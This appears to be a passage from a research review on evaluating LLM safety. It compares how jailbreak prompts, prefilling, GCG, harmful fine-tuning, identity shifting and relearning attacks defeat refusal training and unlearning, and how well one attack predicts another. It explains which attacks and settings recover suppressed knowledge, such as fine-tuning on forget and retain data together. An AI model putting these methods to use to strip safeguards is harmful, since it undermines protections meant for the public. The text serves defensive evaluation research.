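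To test the idea, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on responses that begin with up to 100 tokens of harmful text and then switch to a refusal, so that the model would also learn to refuse at later positions in a response. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Attack | Original chat model | After deeper refusal training |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
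| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| GCG prompt | 36.5 | 18.4 |

One change to the model weakened all of these attacks, which is better evidence of a common cause than a correlation would be. Prefilling's success fell by more than 90% but GCG's fell by only about half, so GCG probably also works in some other way. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training that suppressed unsafe text more strongly throughout the response also made three models more resistant to prefilling.

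Harmful fine-tuning still worked on the retrained model, though often less well. In a separate experiment, Qi and colleagues restricted how far fine-tuning could change the first five tokens. Training on 100 harmful examples then led to harmful responses on 4.6% of requests, compared with 88.9% without the restriction. Fine-tuning therefore needs to change those tokens to succeed. The restriction protects a company that offers fine-tuning as a service, but someone with the weights can fine-tune without it.

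### Prompts that carry over between models

Models that process text in similar ways may share weaknesses. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested this with jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's refusal training. They applied 33 techniques to each of 313 harmful requests and tried the resulting 10,329 prompts on 20 open models.

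To measure similarity, they gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and found, for every prompt, the 100 others with the closest activations. The similarity of two models is then

shared neighbour links ÷ all neighbour links in either model.

The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Transfer was never weak between very similar models, but it varied between dissimilar ones. In one case, training a model to imitate another's answers to harmless questions raised their similarity from 0.28 to 0.42, and jailbreaks that worked on the imitator became more effective against the model it had imitated. *One Leak Away* (2025) found that activations in a base model predict, with about 75% accuracy, which jailbreaks also work on a fine-tuned version that wasn't used to build the predictor.

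These studies compare one attack on two models, so they don't show that success with one kind of attack predicts success with another. The eight unlearned Llama checkpoints that Jang and colleagues tested are also a counterexample. They share a base model, and most were trained to process harmless text as before, yet the Hindi passage worked only on ELM. Similarity on harmless prompts probably doesn't capture the change that unlearning makes.

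### Fine-tuning attacks that work differently inside the model

*No Two Devils Alike* (Leong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence against a single mechanism. They attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat in two ways, each with only ten examples. One attack trained the model on harmful requests with harmful answers. The other, identity shifting, trained it to present itself as an assistant that always obeys. Both raised the average harmfulness of the model's responses from about 1 to about 4.5 on a five-point scale, so an evaluator looking only at the scores would treat the attacks as equivalent.

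The researchers divided a refusal into three stages: detecting that a request is harmful, opening with a refusal, and completing the refusal without harmful content.

At the detection stage, they trained probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones by their activations. The probes worked about as well after identity shifting as on the original model, but their accuracy dropped sharply beyond layer 19 once the model had been trained on harmful answers. Training on harmful answers therefore interferes with the signal that a request is harmful, while identity shifting leaves the signal intact but stops it from producing a refusal. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) similarly found that a signal of harmfulness persists in the activations even deep into a harmful response.

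The attacks have more in common at the start of the response, where both make compliant words such as "Here" more likely, mainly through the last layer and the attention mechanism in the upper layers. But the harmful-answer attack reduces the scores of refusal words about twice as much as the other attack does, partly through layers 18 to 23.

At the last stage, Leong and colleagues started the attacked models' responses with a refusal. Even after 50 tokens of refusal, the models gave unsafe responses about half as often as they did without it. Identity shifting generally did more damage than the other attack. This limits the account by Qi and colleagues, since a model whose only fault was a bad opening should have kept refusing. *No, of Course I Can!* (2025) goes further with a fine-tuning attack that keeps the opening refusal and changes what follows.

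These results all come from one model, so Leong and colleagues could not test whether the two attacks rank models differently. Their result suggests that the rankings might differ, because a defence that strengthens the harmfulness signal could stop the harmful-answer attack but do little against identity shifting.

### What the accounts predict about correlations

A simple formula can express the shared-mechanism account. Let *L* be the number of points that unlearning has suppressed, *d* the difficulty of undoing the change and *p* the strength of the attack. Then

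attack gain = *L* × min(1, *p* ÷ *d*).

Take three invented models that have each lost 40 points, with difficulties of 2, 4 and 8:

| Attack strength | *d* = 2 | *d* = 4 | *d* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| 8 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The gains from the two weaker attacks are perfectly correlated across the models. The strongest attack recovers everything from every model, so its gains don't vary and can't be used to rank the models, even though all three attacks undo the same change. Its gain is still an upper bound on the gains from the weaker attacks.

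This resembles the results on the 65 unlearned models, where the success of prompt attacks correlated somewhat with that of milder tampering attacks, such as embedding and latent attacks, but not with that of adversarial fine-tuning. The lack of correlation is only weak evidence for a separate mechanism, because adversarial fine-tuning returned most models to about the same score, which left little variation to correlate with. Benign fine-tuning also changes the weights, but its success correlated with that of prompt attacks, as expected for a weaker attack if the attacks share a mechanism.

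If there are distinct mechanisms, each model has a separate level of resistance to each kind of attack. Suppose one model mainly scrambles its activations on hazardous text, while another processes the text normally and suppresses the answer at the end. Removing directions in the early layers might restore the first model's knowledge and fail on the second, and an attack on the output might do the reverse. The models' ranking could then differ between the two attacks, even if neither attack was stronger overall. Correlations between attacks would also depend on which unlearning methods the study included, and might disappear when a new method was added.

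The toxicity results on GPT-2 Medium fit this account better. Circuit breakers withstood direction removal but failed under relearning. Of the three methods that enhanced GCG affected most, DPO gained least from relearning. Assigning each model one level of difficulty for all attacks cannot explain both patterns, and the attacks were not all strong enough to hide differences between the models. The results on the three Zephyr models fit the shared account, except for those from the logit lens, so the two accounts may apply to different sets of models.

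Qi and colleagues' retraining experiment suggests a more direct way to test whether attacks rely on the same flaw. An evaluator could take one unlearned model, make its suppression harder to undo in a particular way, and rerun every attack. Attacks that weaken together probably share a flaw, and any attack that works as well as before must rely on a different one.

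## Refusal-trained models under jailbreaks and tampering

Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests but leaves its knowledge in place. An attack, such as a jailbreak prompt, therefore tests only how easily someone can get the model to use that knowledge. For these models, the attack gain is the rise in compliance with harmful requests.

Che and colleagues repeated their experiment on nine refusal-trained models, using the same eleven kinds of attack. The results are harder to interpret than those for unlearning because the sample is very small and compliance is harder to score than multiple-choice answers.

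### Scoring compliance

A model can fail to help without refusing, for example by writing nonsense. Che and colleagues therefore used StrongREJECT, a scoring method from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. A second language model acts as judge. It decides whether the response is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing the response is. The score is

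score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2,

where *refused* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and both ratings run from 0 to 1 after conversion from a five-point scale. A vague and unconvincing answer scores 0, the same as a refusal.

To test StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues paid people to rate 1,361 responses, mostly to prompts from 17 jailbreaks, and compared the human ranking of the jailbreaks with those from automated judges. StrongREJECT had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human ranking. The correlation was −0.39 for a judge that only searched for refusal phrases, so it tended to rank the less useful jailbreaks higher. The researchers also found that jailbreaks that get past refusal training tend to make the model less capable. An earlier paper had reported 43% success against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic, but when Souly and colleagues tried this,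 the answers were mostly empty or incoherent.

The scoring method also affects comparisons between models. One of the nine models responds to harmful requests with random-seeming text, as its developers intended. A search for refusal phrases would count that text as compliance, while StrongREJECT should give it a score near 0.

### Nine versions of one model

All nine models derive from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One is Meta's original. Developers trained seven others further to refuse harmful requests, using methods that include representation rerouting (the source of the random-seeming text), TAR, and training while an adversary disturbs the model's activations. The developer of the ninth, Lexi-Uncensored, trained it to comply with any request.

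The adversarial fine-tuning attacks used 16 or 64 examples of compliance with harmful requests and ran for 2 to 16 steps. Unlike in the unlearning experiments, every listed setting stayed within the stated limit of 16 steps. The paper's main text gives Wikipedia text as the benign fine-tuning data, but the list of settings gives UltraChat, a collection of ordinary chat conversations. Training on conversations in which an assistant answers every request may weaken refusals more than training on encyclopedia articles.

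On eight of the nine models, the better of LoRA and full fine-tuning did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks. The exception was Lexi-Uncensored, which had few refusals left to overcome. The bound also failed on the original model in the unlearning experiments. It matters least for models like these two, where attacks have little to recover.

The evidence for the bound is still weak. If the models were independent, one exception in nine would be compatible with a true exception rate of up to about 43%, at 95% confidence. Leaving out Lexi-Uncensored lowers the limit to 31%, the same as for the eight unlearning methods.

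Che and colleagues found no clear correlation between the success of tampering and the success of the best prompt attack, which they attribute to the small sample. With nine independent models, a correlation has to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of this size would detect it only about one time in four. An observed correlation of 0 would be compatible with any true value from −0.66 to 0.66. The result therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the correlations found on unlearned models.

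There is also reason to expect a weaker correlation here, because the eight refusal-trained models should all start with low compliance, leaving attacks similar room to raise it. The unlearned models differed in how much room they left for improvement, which made attacks on them appear to agree.

### Why three components explain so much

In the component analysis, three components accounted for 96% of the variation in attack success, compared with 89% for the unlearned models. Much of this difference is due to the sample size, so it adds less than it seems to the evidence that the attacks exploit related weaknesses.

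With only nine models, the centred results can vary in at most eight independent directions, even though there are eleven attacks. The analysis picks as its three components the directions in which this sample varies most. Even if the attacks were unrelated and equally variable, these components would cover roughly 70% of the variation by chance, compared with 27% in a very large sample. If some attacks varied more than others, the chance figure would be higher than 70%.

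The first component has positive values for all eleven attacks, so it mostly measures how susceptible a model is to attacks overall. Lexi-Uncensored could produce this pattern almost by itself. It already complies, so no attack can raise its compliance much, and this separates it from the other eight models on every attack.

### A multi-turn attack

Che and colleagues also tested a proprietary attack called Cascade. Haize Labs, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, introduced it in October 2024 to automate attacks that span several messages. The other attacks in the study all used a single message.

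Tampering success correlated well with Cascade's success but did not generally exceed it, so for these models claim (a) from the first section held and claim (b) did not. An evaluator who treated the fine-tuning gain as an upper limit on what any prompt could achieve would have underestimated what Cascade could achieve in a conversation. This failure of the bound is more serious than the one with Lexi-Uncensored, because Cascade is a strong attack that an ordinary user could carry out.

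One unusual model could explain why gains from tampering correlated with gains from Cascade but not with gains from the best single-message prompt. In an invented example, eight models gain an average of 70 points under fine-tuning and 70 under Cascade, with a standard deviation of 10 in each case and no correlation between the two. An uncensored ninth model gains 10 points under each. The correlation is 0 among the eight models but 0.80 across all nine. Now suppose that the best prompt attack gains an average of 15 points on the eight models, again uncorrelated with fine-tuning, and 15 on the uncensored one. The correlation between fine-tuning and the prompt attack across all nine is then 0.

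Recalculating the real correlations without Lexi-Uncensored would show whether this is what happened. If the correlation with Cascade holds among the other eight models, it would be some of the better evidence that success at tampering can predict success with an unfamiliar attack, since Cascade works quite differently from the attacks in the original suite.

### Thirty prompt attacks on ten models

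The five prompt attacks gave closely matching results on the 65 unlearned models. Larger studies of jailbreaks suggest that running one jailbreak would not give an evaluator a good idea of how a model would fare against the rest.

Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, used AI agents to turn published descriptions of 30 jailbreaks into working code, then ran them all on ten models with the same requests and judge. GPT-5.1 complied with 29.5% of requests on average, but the rate ranged from 0% under six of the attacks to 94% under another. GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, had a much lower average, 9%. Half the attacks never worked on it, but Mousetrap succeeded 82% of the time.

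An average describes GPT-OSS-120B poorly, because an attacker can choose Mousetrap. A small test could easily miss the problem. Only five of the 30 attacks reached 20% on this model, so an evaluator who picked one at random would have an 83% chance of seeing a lower rate. Even with five attacks picked at random, the chance that all of them stay below 20% is

(25 × 24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ÷ (30 × 29 × 28 × 27 × 26) ≈ 0.37.

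How models rank by vulnerability also depends on the type of attack. Attacks that generate many versions of a prompt and keep the best succeeded on 51% of requests to GPT-5.1 and 45% of requests to GPT-4. Attacks that revise the prompt in response to the model's answers succeeded on 27% of requests to GPT-5.1 and 72% of requests to GPT-4.

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides a second set of results, for 13 jailbreaks on ten models. The table shows the percentage of requests on which three of the jailbreaks succeeded against five of the models.

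| Model | LLM-Adaptive | ReNeLLM | ActorBreaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 97 | 66 | 68 |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 0 | 0 | 73 |
| o1-mini | 0 | 68.5 | 53 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5 | 79.5 | 35.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0 | 27 | 25 |

LLM-Adaptive searches for a prompt that makes the model likely to begin its response by complying, ReNeLLM rewrites the request and embeds it in another task, and ActorBreaker carries out its attack through a conversation. Qwen2.5-Max completely withstood LLM-Adaptive and ReNeLLM but was the most vulnerable of the five models to ActorBreaker.

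The paper does not calculate how strongly the attacks correlate, but this can be done from its full results. Across the ten models, the correlations for the 78 pairs of the 13 attacks range from −0.01 to 0.87, with a median of 0.55. Only six are above 0.78, the lowest correlation among prompt attacks on the unlearned models. Each coefficient is imprecise with only ten models, but the correlations are much lower overall than those for the unlearned models. Most are still positive, so the results of one jailbreak give some information about the others.

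### Why prompt attacks agreed on unlearned models

Several differences between the experiments could explain the gap. The most obvious is that all 65 unlearned models share a base model, and many are neighbouring checkpoints from one training run, while the jailbreak studies compare models from different developers with different safety training. A developer may also have trained a model against some published attacks and not others, which would produce the mixture of zeros and high rates seen on GPT-5.1. None of the unlearning methods included training against the prompt attacks in the suite.

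The attacks also differed in how closely they were tailored to each request. In the unlearning study, one string had to work for every question, so it could succeed only by exploiting a weakness that affected most of them. Many jailbreaks build a new prompt around each request, and a model may refuse a request disguised one way but answer one disguised another way. The unlearning researchers had also dropped two attacks that consistently failed, whereas the jailbreak researchers kept attacks that failed on particular models. Finally, the unlearned models differed in how much there was to recover, which made the attacks' results look more alike.

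If the agreement arises because the models share a base model, an evaluator could use one prompt attack in place of others when comparing versions of a single model, but not when comparing models from different companies. If it arises because the attacks use universal strings, it might disappear even on the 65 models once the attacks target individual questions. Running such targeted attacks on the released checkpoints would help distinguish the two explanations.

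### Changing the judge or the number of attempts

Some of the disagreement between attacks may come from how their success is measured. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight jailbreaks on three small open models, with 50 requests. They scored the responses with three judges: a check for refusal phrases, a trained classifier, and a language model following the StrongREJECT instructions. The table gives the average success rate over the three models, in percent.

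| Attack | Refusal phrases | Classifier | StrongREJECT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| PAIR | 91.3 | 46.0 | 20.7 |
| Rewriting | 88.0 | 15.3 | 22.7 |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 66.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| GCG | 66.0 | 21.3 | 26.7 |
| AutoDAN (evolving prompts) | 63.3 | 6.7 | 36.7 |
| Persuasion | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |
| Harmful examples in the prompt | 14.0 | 1.3 | 15.3 |

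Translation is the best attack according to the first two judges and the worst according to the third. In 31 of the 50 responses the researchers reviewed from one model, the model had only translated the request back into English. The first and third columns have a rank correlation of about −0.45, close to the −0.39 that Souly and colleagues found between refusal phrases and human ratings.

An attack's success rate also depends on the number of attempts. On one model, rewriting initially succeeded on 64% of requests and DeepInception on 32%. Nguyen and colleagues then set both to five responses per request, which gave rewriting fewer attempts and DeepInception more. Rewriting's rate fell to 16% and DeepInception's rose to 66%. They also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

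More attempts can reverse the order of models as well. Suppose that model A always complies with 30% of requests and never with the rest, while model B has a 5% chance of complying with any request on each attempt. After one attempt, the success rates are 30% for A and 5% for B. After 50 independent attempts, A is still at 30%, but B has reached

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92.

The scores before and after an attack should be measured with the same number of attempts. When Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each harmful request 100 times without a jailbreak, it gave at least one successful response to 50% of the requests, as judged by the StrongREJECT instructions. With a single attempt, the rate was 0%. An attack that reached 60% with 100 attempts would score 60 points above the single-attempt rate, but only 10 points above the 100-attempt rate.

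The study ran its full experiment only once and did not check the third judge against human ratings, so the exact rates are uncertain. But a 93-point difference between judges is too large to be due to chance.

### Ranking jailbreaks and ranking models

A correlation across jailbreaks measures whether the jailbreaks that work best in one setting also work best in another. To judge a new model from its result under one attack, an evaluator instead needs a correlation across models, which compares many models under two attacks.

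*Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) reports that jailbreaks which are more severe as prompts also tend to be more severe when used in fine-tuning.

That pattern could hold on every model without helping to rank the models. Suppose three jailbreaks have prompt gains of 10, 30 and 50 points on model A, and fine-tuning gains of 60, 70 and 80. On model B, the prompt gains are 0, 20 and 40, and the fine-tuning gains are 70, 80 and 90. The correlation between prompt gains and fine-tuning gains is 1 on both models, but A is more vulnerable than B to all three jailbreaks as prompts and less vulnerable to all three in fine-tuning.

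For the same reason, a judge that reverses the ranking of attacks may leave the ranking of models intact. In Nguyen and colleagues' results, attacks had the highest overall success rate on Vicuna-7B under all three judges. Comparisons between models on individual attacks were less consistent. Rewriting worked about equally well on Vicuna-7B (98%) and Qwen3-8B (100%) when judged by refusal phrases, but the rates were 64% and 4% under the StrongREJECT instructions.

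### How measurement error distorts a correlation

Random error makes two attacks look less related than they are. With 50 requests and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is about 7 points. If the models' true rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, the share of the observed variation that reflects real differences is

10² ÷ (10² + 7²) ≈ 0.67.

When both attacks have this much independent error, the observed correlation is about 0.67 times the true one, so a true correlation of 0.9 would appear as about 0.6. Variation between repeated runs can add further error. In *SoK*, Xu and colleagues generated ten ReNeLLM prompts for each of 12 questions, and on every question some prompts succeeded and others failed.

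Errors that two attacks share instead raise the correlation between their results. Suppose a judge scores one model too high and another too low because of their writing styles, whatever the attack. If these errors also have a standard deviation of 10 points, the results of two unrelated attacks will have a correlation of 0.5, because half the variance in each comes from the judge. Using a single judge throughout a study makes the results easier to compare but does not remove this problem.

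Adding requests reduces random error but not a judge's bias. To detect the bias, researchers would need people to rate a sample of responses from every combination of model and attack, because a judge that is accurate on average can still be wrong about one model's responses to one attack. With only nine or ten models, a few such errors can change the correlation substantially.

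## Weak and strong versions of the same fine-tuning attack

A model's resistance to a short fine-tuning attack is a poor guide to its resistance to a longer run of the same attack, even though a longer run should be easier to predict than a different kind of attack. A model that is hardly affected by 16 steps of fine-tuning may be affected much more by 500. The short attack is an especially poor guide when it recovers nothing from any model.

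### Forty settings for each attack

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) tests nine tampering attacks on 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Eight fine-tune the model. Of these, two use harmless text, two use harmful answers, one uses harmful answers in French, and three teach the model to comply when a prompt contains a particular phrase or framing. The ninth is an embedding attack.

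For each combination of model and fine-tuning attack, an automated search tried 40 settings, varying the learning rate (the size of each update), the number of steps and the prompt format. The researchers discarded any setting that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than 10%, then kept the remaining setting with the highest StrongREJECT score. The limit rules out attacks that produce compliance by breaking the model. Without it, the most harmful full fine-tuning run on Qwen3-8B lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by about 41 points.

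Under its most effective attack, every model scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT, where the maximum is 1. The worst-case scores therefore fall in a narrow range, which makes the models hard to tell apart. The same was true of adversarial fine-tuning on the 65 unlearned models.

The embedding attack was much weaker than fine-tuning on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. But it was tried with only one setting per model, because a run takes seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning run. If an attack's scores across settings have a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of 40 settings will score about 0.22 above the average. The researchers took their one embedding setting from an earlier paper in which it had worked well, so it was probably better than average. Even so, part of the difference between the attacks may be due to how many settings were tried for each.

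### Defences that work only against weak attacks

Contrastive representation learning (CRL), one of the defences in TamperBench, trains a model to give all harmful prompts similar activations, so that the model cannot distinguish them well enough to answer in detail. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CRL lowered the StrongREJECT score after benign fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. After malicious fine-tuning, the score was 0.85 with or without CRL. By these scores, an evaluator who used benign fine-tuning as a proxy would have wrongly concluded that CRL also resists malicious fine-tuning. Scores from a second automated judge showed a small benefit against malicious attacks, 0.70 with CRL and 0.76 without it.

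CRL did much better in an earlier version of the paper, which called it Triplet. It reduced the average score under malicious attacks by 0.25, but the worst-case score by only 0.01. The harmful fine-tuning attacks used 64 examples in that version and 1,350 in the later one. The researchers also changed the source of the harmful data and the range of settings, so the number of examples may not explain the whole change. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they ran a LoRA attack with 64 and 3,000 harmful examples, trying 70 settings for each. The larger data set gave higher scores, up to about 0.7, at a similar level of general ability.

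Booster is a defence that simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning during safety training and penalises whatever that step would gain. Hossain and colleagues tested 30 versions and chose the one that did best against a weakened attack, which used at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. On Qwen3-8B, the chosen version cut the score under the weakened attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but scores under the strong attack stayed at 0.82 or above.

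Both results fit the earlier formula, in which an attack's gain grows with its strength until nothing is left to recover. If we treat the scores as gains from zero, Booster made the model eight times harder to attack (0.56 ÷ 0.07 = 8). But fine-tuning on purely harmful data uses 50 times the share of harmful examples. If strength grew in proportion to that share, the gain of 0.07 would become 3.5, far above the maximum score of 1. Booster would then have increased the strength an attack needs without lowering what a strong attacker could achieve. The search may also have tailored Booster to the weakened attack, in which case 0.07 would underestimate the gain even from other attacks of the same strength.

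It is less clear how much longer the strong attack ran. The listed settings allow up to 1,024 steps but also specify a single pass through the 1,350 examples, which takes about 85 steps at the stated batch size of 16. If training stopped after that pass, the strong attack was hardly longer than the weakened one, and most of the difference came from the data.

### The same attack, continued

In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of attack length by tracking one fine-tuning attack as it ran. They applied six defences, including Booster, to four open models, then fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful answers for 3,375 steps at three learning rates. They measured harm and general ability at 21 points during each run. All 72 runs on defended models ended with a higher StrongREJECT score than they started with, by an average of 0.372.

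At the highest learning rate, the six defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended version finished at 0.528. One of the six defences, SAM-unlearning, was originally a method for unlearning hazardous biology, and the researchers adapted it to harmful answers.

The exception was a defence called VAA on Zephyr-7B, where the score never exceeded 0.069, but the defence had already lowered the model's general ability from 0.664 to 0.425. With VAA on Qwen3-8B, harm rose to a peak of 0.363, but general ability fell from 0.455 to 0.255 over the attack, so an attacker would have ended up with a more compliant but much less capable model.

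A measurement taken early in a long run may also differ from the result of a short attack. The learning rate in these runs rose over the first 337 steps, so at step 64 it was about a fifth of its peak. An attacker who planned for 64 steps would probably reach the peak learning rate sooner and do more damage by then. Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination once, so small differences between defences are the least reliable.

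Repeated runs of an attack can differ widely even with the same budget. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) repeated the published attacks on RepNoise and TAR five times each, with the examples in random order. At two of the learning rates tested on RepNoise, the most successful of the five runs made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one. They report that random variation was enough to make TAR fail too, although TAR had appeared to resist up to 5,000 steps in its original evaluation.

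Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, report more stable results. They fine-tune a model for 500 steps and test it every 100. At each test, they calculate

resistance = (1 − WMDP-Bio accuracy) × general ability,

and they then combine the values over the whole attack. A model that holds out for 400 steps therefore scores better than one that gives way after 50, even if both end in the same state. The multiplication penalises models that are safe because they no longer work. TAR had the lowest score of the 11 models for this reason.

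Dahlgren and Muhamed found that these scores changed little when they varied the attack settings, and they suggest that the measure reflects the model more than the attack. But eight of the 11 models had no unlearning or other safeguard against tampering. Fine-tuning cannot restore biology knowledge that a model never lost, so the scores of those eight should be stable under almost any attack. The claim would need testing on models that have lost knowledge fine-tuning might restore.

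### Relearning with three sets of data

*Distance Is Not Enough*, a study from August 2026, varies the fine-tuning attack on unlearned models. Most of its experiments use small Llama models that had learned facts about fictitious authors and then unlearned 1%, 5% or 10% of the material. It measures recovery by extraction strength. The evaluator asks a question, supplies the beginning of the correct answer, and checks whether the model completes the rest word for word. If the answer has *n* tokens and the model needs at least *k* of them before it can do this, then

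extraction strength = 1 − *k* ÷ *n*.

A model that needs the first 15 tokens of a 20-token answer scores 0.25, and one that needs none scores 1.

The attacker fine-tunes the model for one pass through the retain set, the forget set, or both. Training on the retain set resembles ordinary further use of the model, while in the other two cases the attacker has obtained the forgotten text. The table gives extraction strength for the 3-billion-parameter model, averaged over the three sizes of forget set. The control is a model that never saw the forget set. Gradient ascent raises the model's error on the forget set without protecting its performance on other data. Selective pruning and FRP, the study's own method, delete weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set.

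| Method | Before attack | Retain set | Forget set | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.085 | 0.082 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.120 | 0.331 | 0.222 | 0.497 |
| GradDiff | 0.195 | 0.380 | 0.454 | 0.553 |
| NPO | 0.082 | 0.108 | 0.175 | 0.281 |
| RMU | 0.054 | 0.123 | 0.139 | 0.755 |
| Selective pruning | 0.187 | 0.299 | 0.431 | 0.443 |
| FRP | 0.093 | 0.127 | 0.132 | 0.195 |

RMU looks fairly secure against fine-tuning on the retain set or the forget set alone, but it is the worst of the six methods against fine-tuning on both. The difference is largest when the model had to forget 10% of the material, where its extraction strength rose from 0.034 before the attack to 0.058 after training on the retain set, 0.075 after the forget set and 0.810 after both. An evaluator who fine-tuned only on the retain set would have concluded that the knowledge was nearly unrecoverable.

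The study offers a possible explanation. When a model trains on a passage, the update to each weight is proportional to the activation that feeds into it. If a weight's input is active only on the forgotten material, training on other text hardly changes that weight, so the change made by unlearning survives. Adding forgotten text to the attacker's training data activates those inputs, which allows the weights to change.

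The three attacks also differ in length. One pass through the forget set takes about 50 steps, while the retain set is at least nine times as large. Training on both sets uses each forgotten example once, just as training on the forget set alone does, so the extra recovery must come from the retain text or the additional steps. Running all three attacks for the same number of steps would help separate these causes.

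The weaker attacks are not always misleading about how methods rank. Rank correlations between the gains, which are not from the study, measure how well each smaller data set predicts the result with both:

| Model size | Retain set and both | Forget set and both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| 3 billion parameters | 0.60 | 0.26 |

These correlations are imprecise because they cover only six methods. The lower values for the larger model come mainly from RMU. On the smaller model, RMU allowed the most knowledge to be regained under every attack, so an evaluator with only the retain set would have identified it as the weakest method. RMU's resistance to retain text also does not extend to another kind of knowledge. On the cybersecurity questions in WMDP, fine-tuning on retain text alone raised the accuracy of an RMU version of Zephyr-7B from 27.0% to 42.4%, close to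 the original model's 44.6%.

### Attacks that recover nothing from any model

Small changes to the settings can affect the result as much as changing the data. The next table covers the 1-billion-parameter model after it unlearned 10% of the material. Each attack is one pass through both sets, and only the learning rate varies.

| Learning rate | Control | RMU | NPO | FRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
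| Before attack | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| 0.000005 | 0.062 | 0.047 | 0.104 | 0.095 |
| 0.00001 | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| 0.00002 | 0.103 | 0.611 | 0.259 | 0.178 |
| 0.00005 | 0.135 | 0.358 | 0.270 | 0.207 |
| 0.0001 | 0.109 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.129 |

At the lowest learning rate, RMU has the lowest score and the smallest gain. Doubling the rate raises its score about tenfold and makes it the most vulnerable of the three methods. At the highest rate, the three methods look alike because the attack has damaged all the models. Even the control, which had nothing to recover, loses about a quarter of its general usefulness.

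The choice of optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight updates, can also make an attack uninformative. With plain stochastic gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.0001, no model's extraction strength rose by more than 0.006. With Adafactor, the control lost half its general usefulness and the FRP model lost nearly three quarters. Neither attack measures robustness, although both produced the low scores that a robust model would. Adagrad left usefulness intact and brought extraction strength to 0.597 for RMU, 0.208 for NPO and 0.137 for FRP. Gradient descent might also have worked at a higher learning rate, since optimizers differ in the rate they need.

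The study therefore excludes any setting under which no unlearned model regains at least 0.10. This rule is sensible, but applying it requires several models. An evaluator who has only one model and gets a low score cannot tell whether the model is robust or the attack is ineffective. Running the same attack on a second model whose knowledge is known to be recoverable would show which is true.

Once an attack works, making it longer seems to change the ranking much less. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the extraction strengths after one pass were 0.461 for RMU, 0.137 for NPO and 0.120 for FRP. After ten passes they were 0.999, 0.820 and 0.752, and the order was the same at every stage in between. The results after one pass predicted how these three models would rank after ten, but not how much the longer attack would recover from NPO and FRP.

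### A measure that needs no attack

Some researchers have tried to predict relearning from the weights alone. One idea is that the further unlearning moves the weights, the harder it should be to reverse. *Distance Is Not Enough* argues that the distance matters less than which weights moved, and proposes a measure called the forget-retain alignment gap.

The calculation first gives every weight two importance scores. Its importance for the forget set, *F*, is the weight's size multiplied by the ratio of its input's activity on forget text to its activity on retain text. Its importance for the retain set, *R*, uses the inverse ratio. If *D* is the squared change that unlearning made to each weight, then

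alignment gap = cos(*F*, *D*) − cos(*R*, *D*),

where cos is cosine similarity, which is high when two lists of numbers are large in the same places. The gap is large when unlearning has mostly changed weights that matter for the forget set and spared the others. It takes 25 seconds to compute for the smaller Llama model, while the shortest relearning attack takes about half an hour.

Across 30 unlearned models that still worked, the alignment gap had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the gain from relearning on both sets. A negative correlation is expected, since a larger gap should mean less recovery. The correlation for distance was weaker, at −0.36. Without the models made with FRP, which follows the same principle as the alignment gap, the correlations were −0.74 for the gap and −0.10 for distance.

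Much of this success may come from distinguishing two kinds of unlearning. Twelve of the 30 models used selective pruning or FRP, which change a small share of the weights by a lot. The other 18 used GradDiff, NPO or RMU, which change nearly all the weights slightly. The pruned models have far larger gaps and mostly regain less. If every pruned model regained less than every other model, a measure that separated the two groups perfectly but ranked models randomly within each would have an expected rank correlation of about −0.72.

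By the study's own account, the measure is too coarse to rank methods of the second kind, and the detailed results suggest it may even rank them in the wrong order. In all six combinations of model size and forget set, NPO had the smallest gap of those three methods, or tied for it, yet regained the least. A developer choosing between NPO and RMU would still need to run an attack.

### What a fine-tuning result must state

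These experiments suggest what an evaluator needs to know before using a fine-tuning result as a proxy:

- The training data. This means the number of examples and also their source, because forget text, retain text and unrelated text can give different rankings.
- The number of steps, with the batch size, learning rate and optimizer. A step count alone does not fix the strength of an attack.
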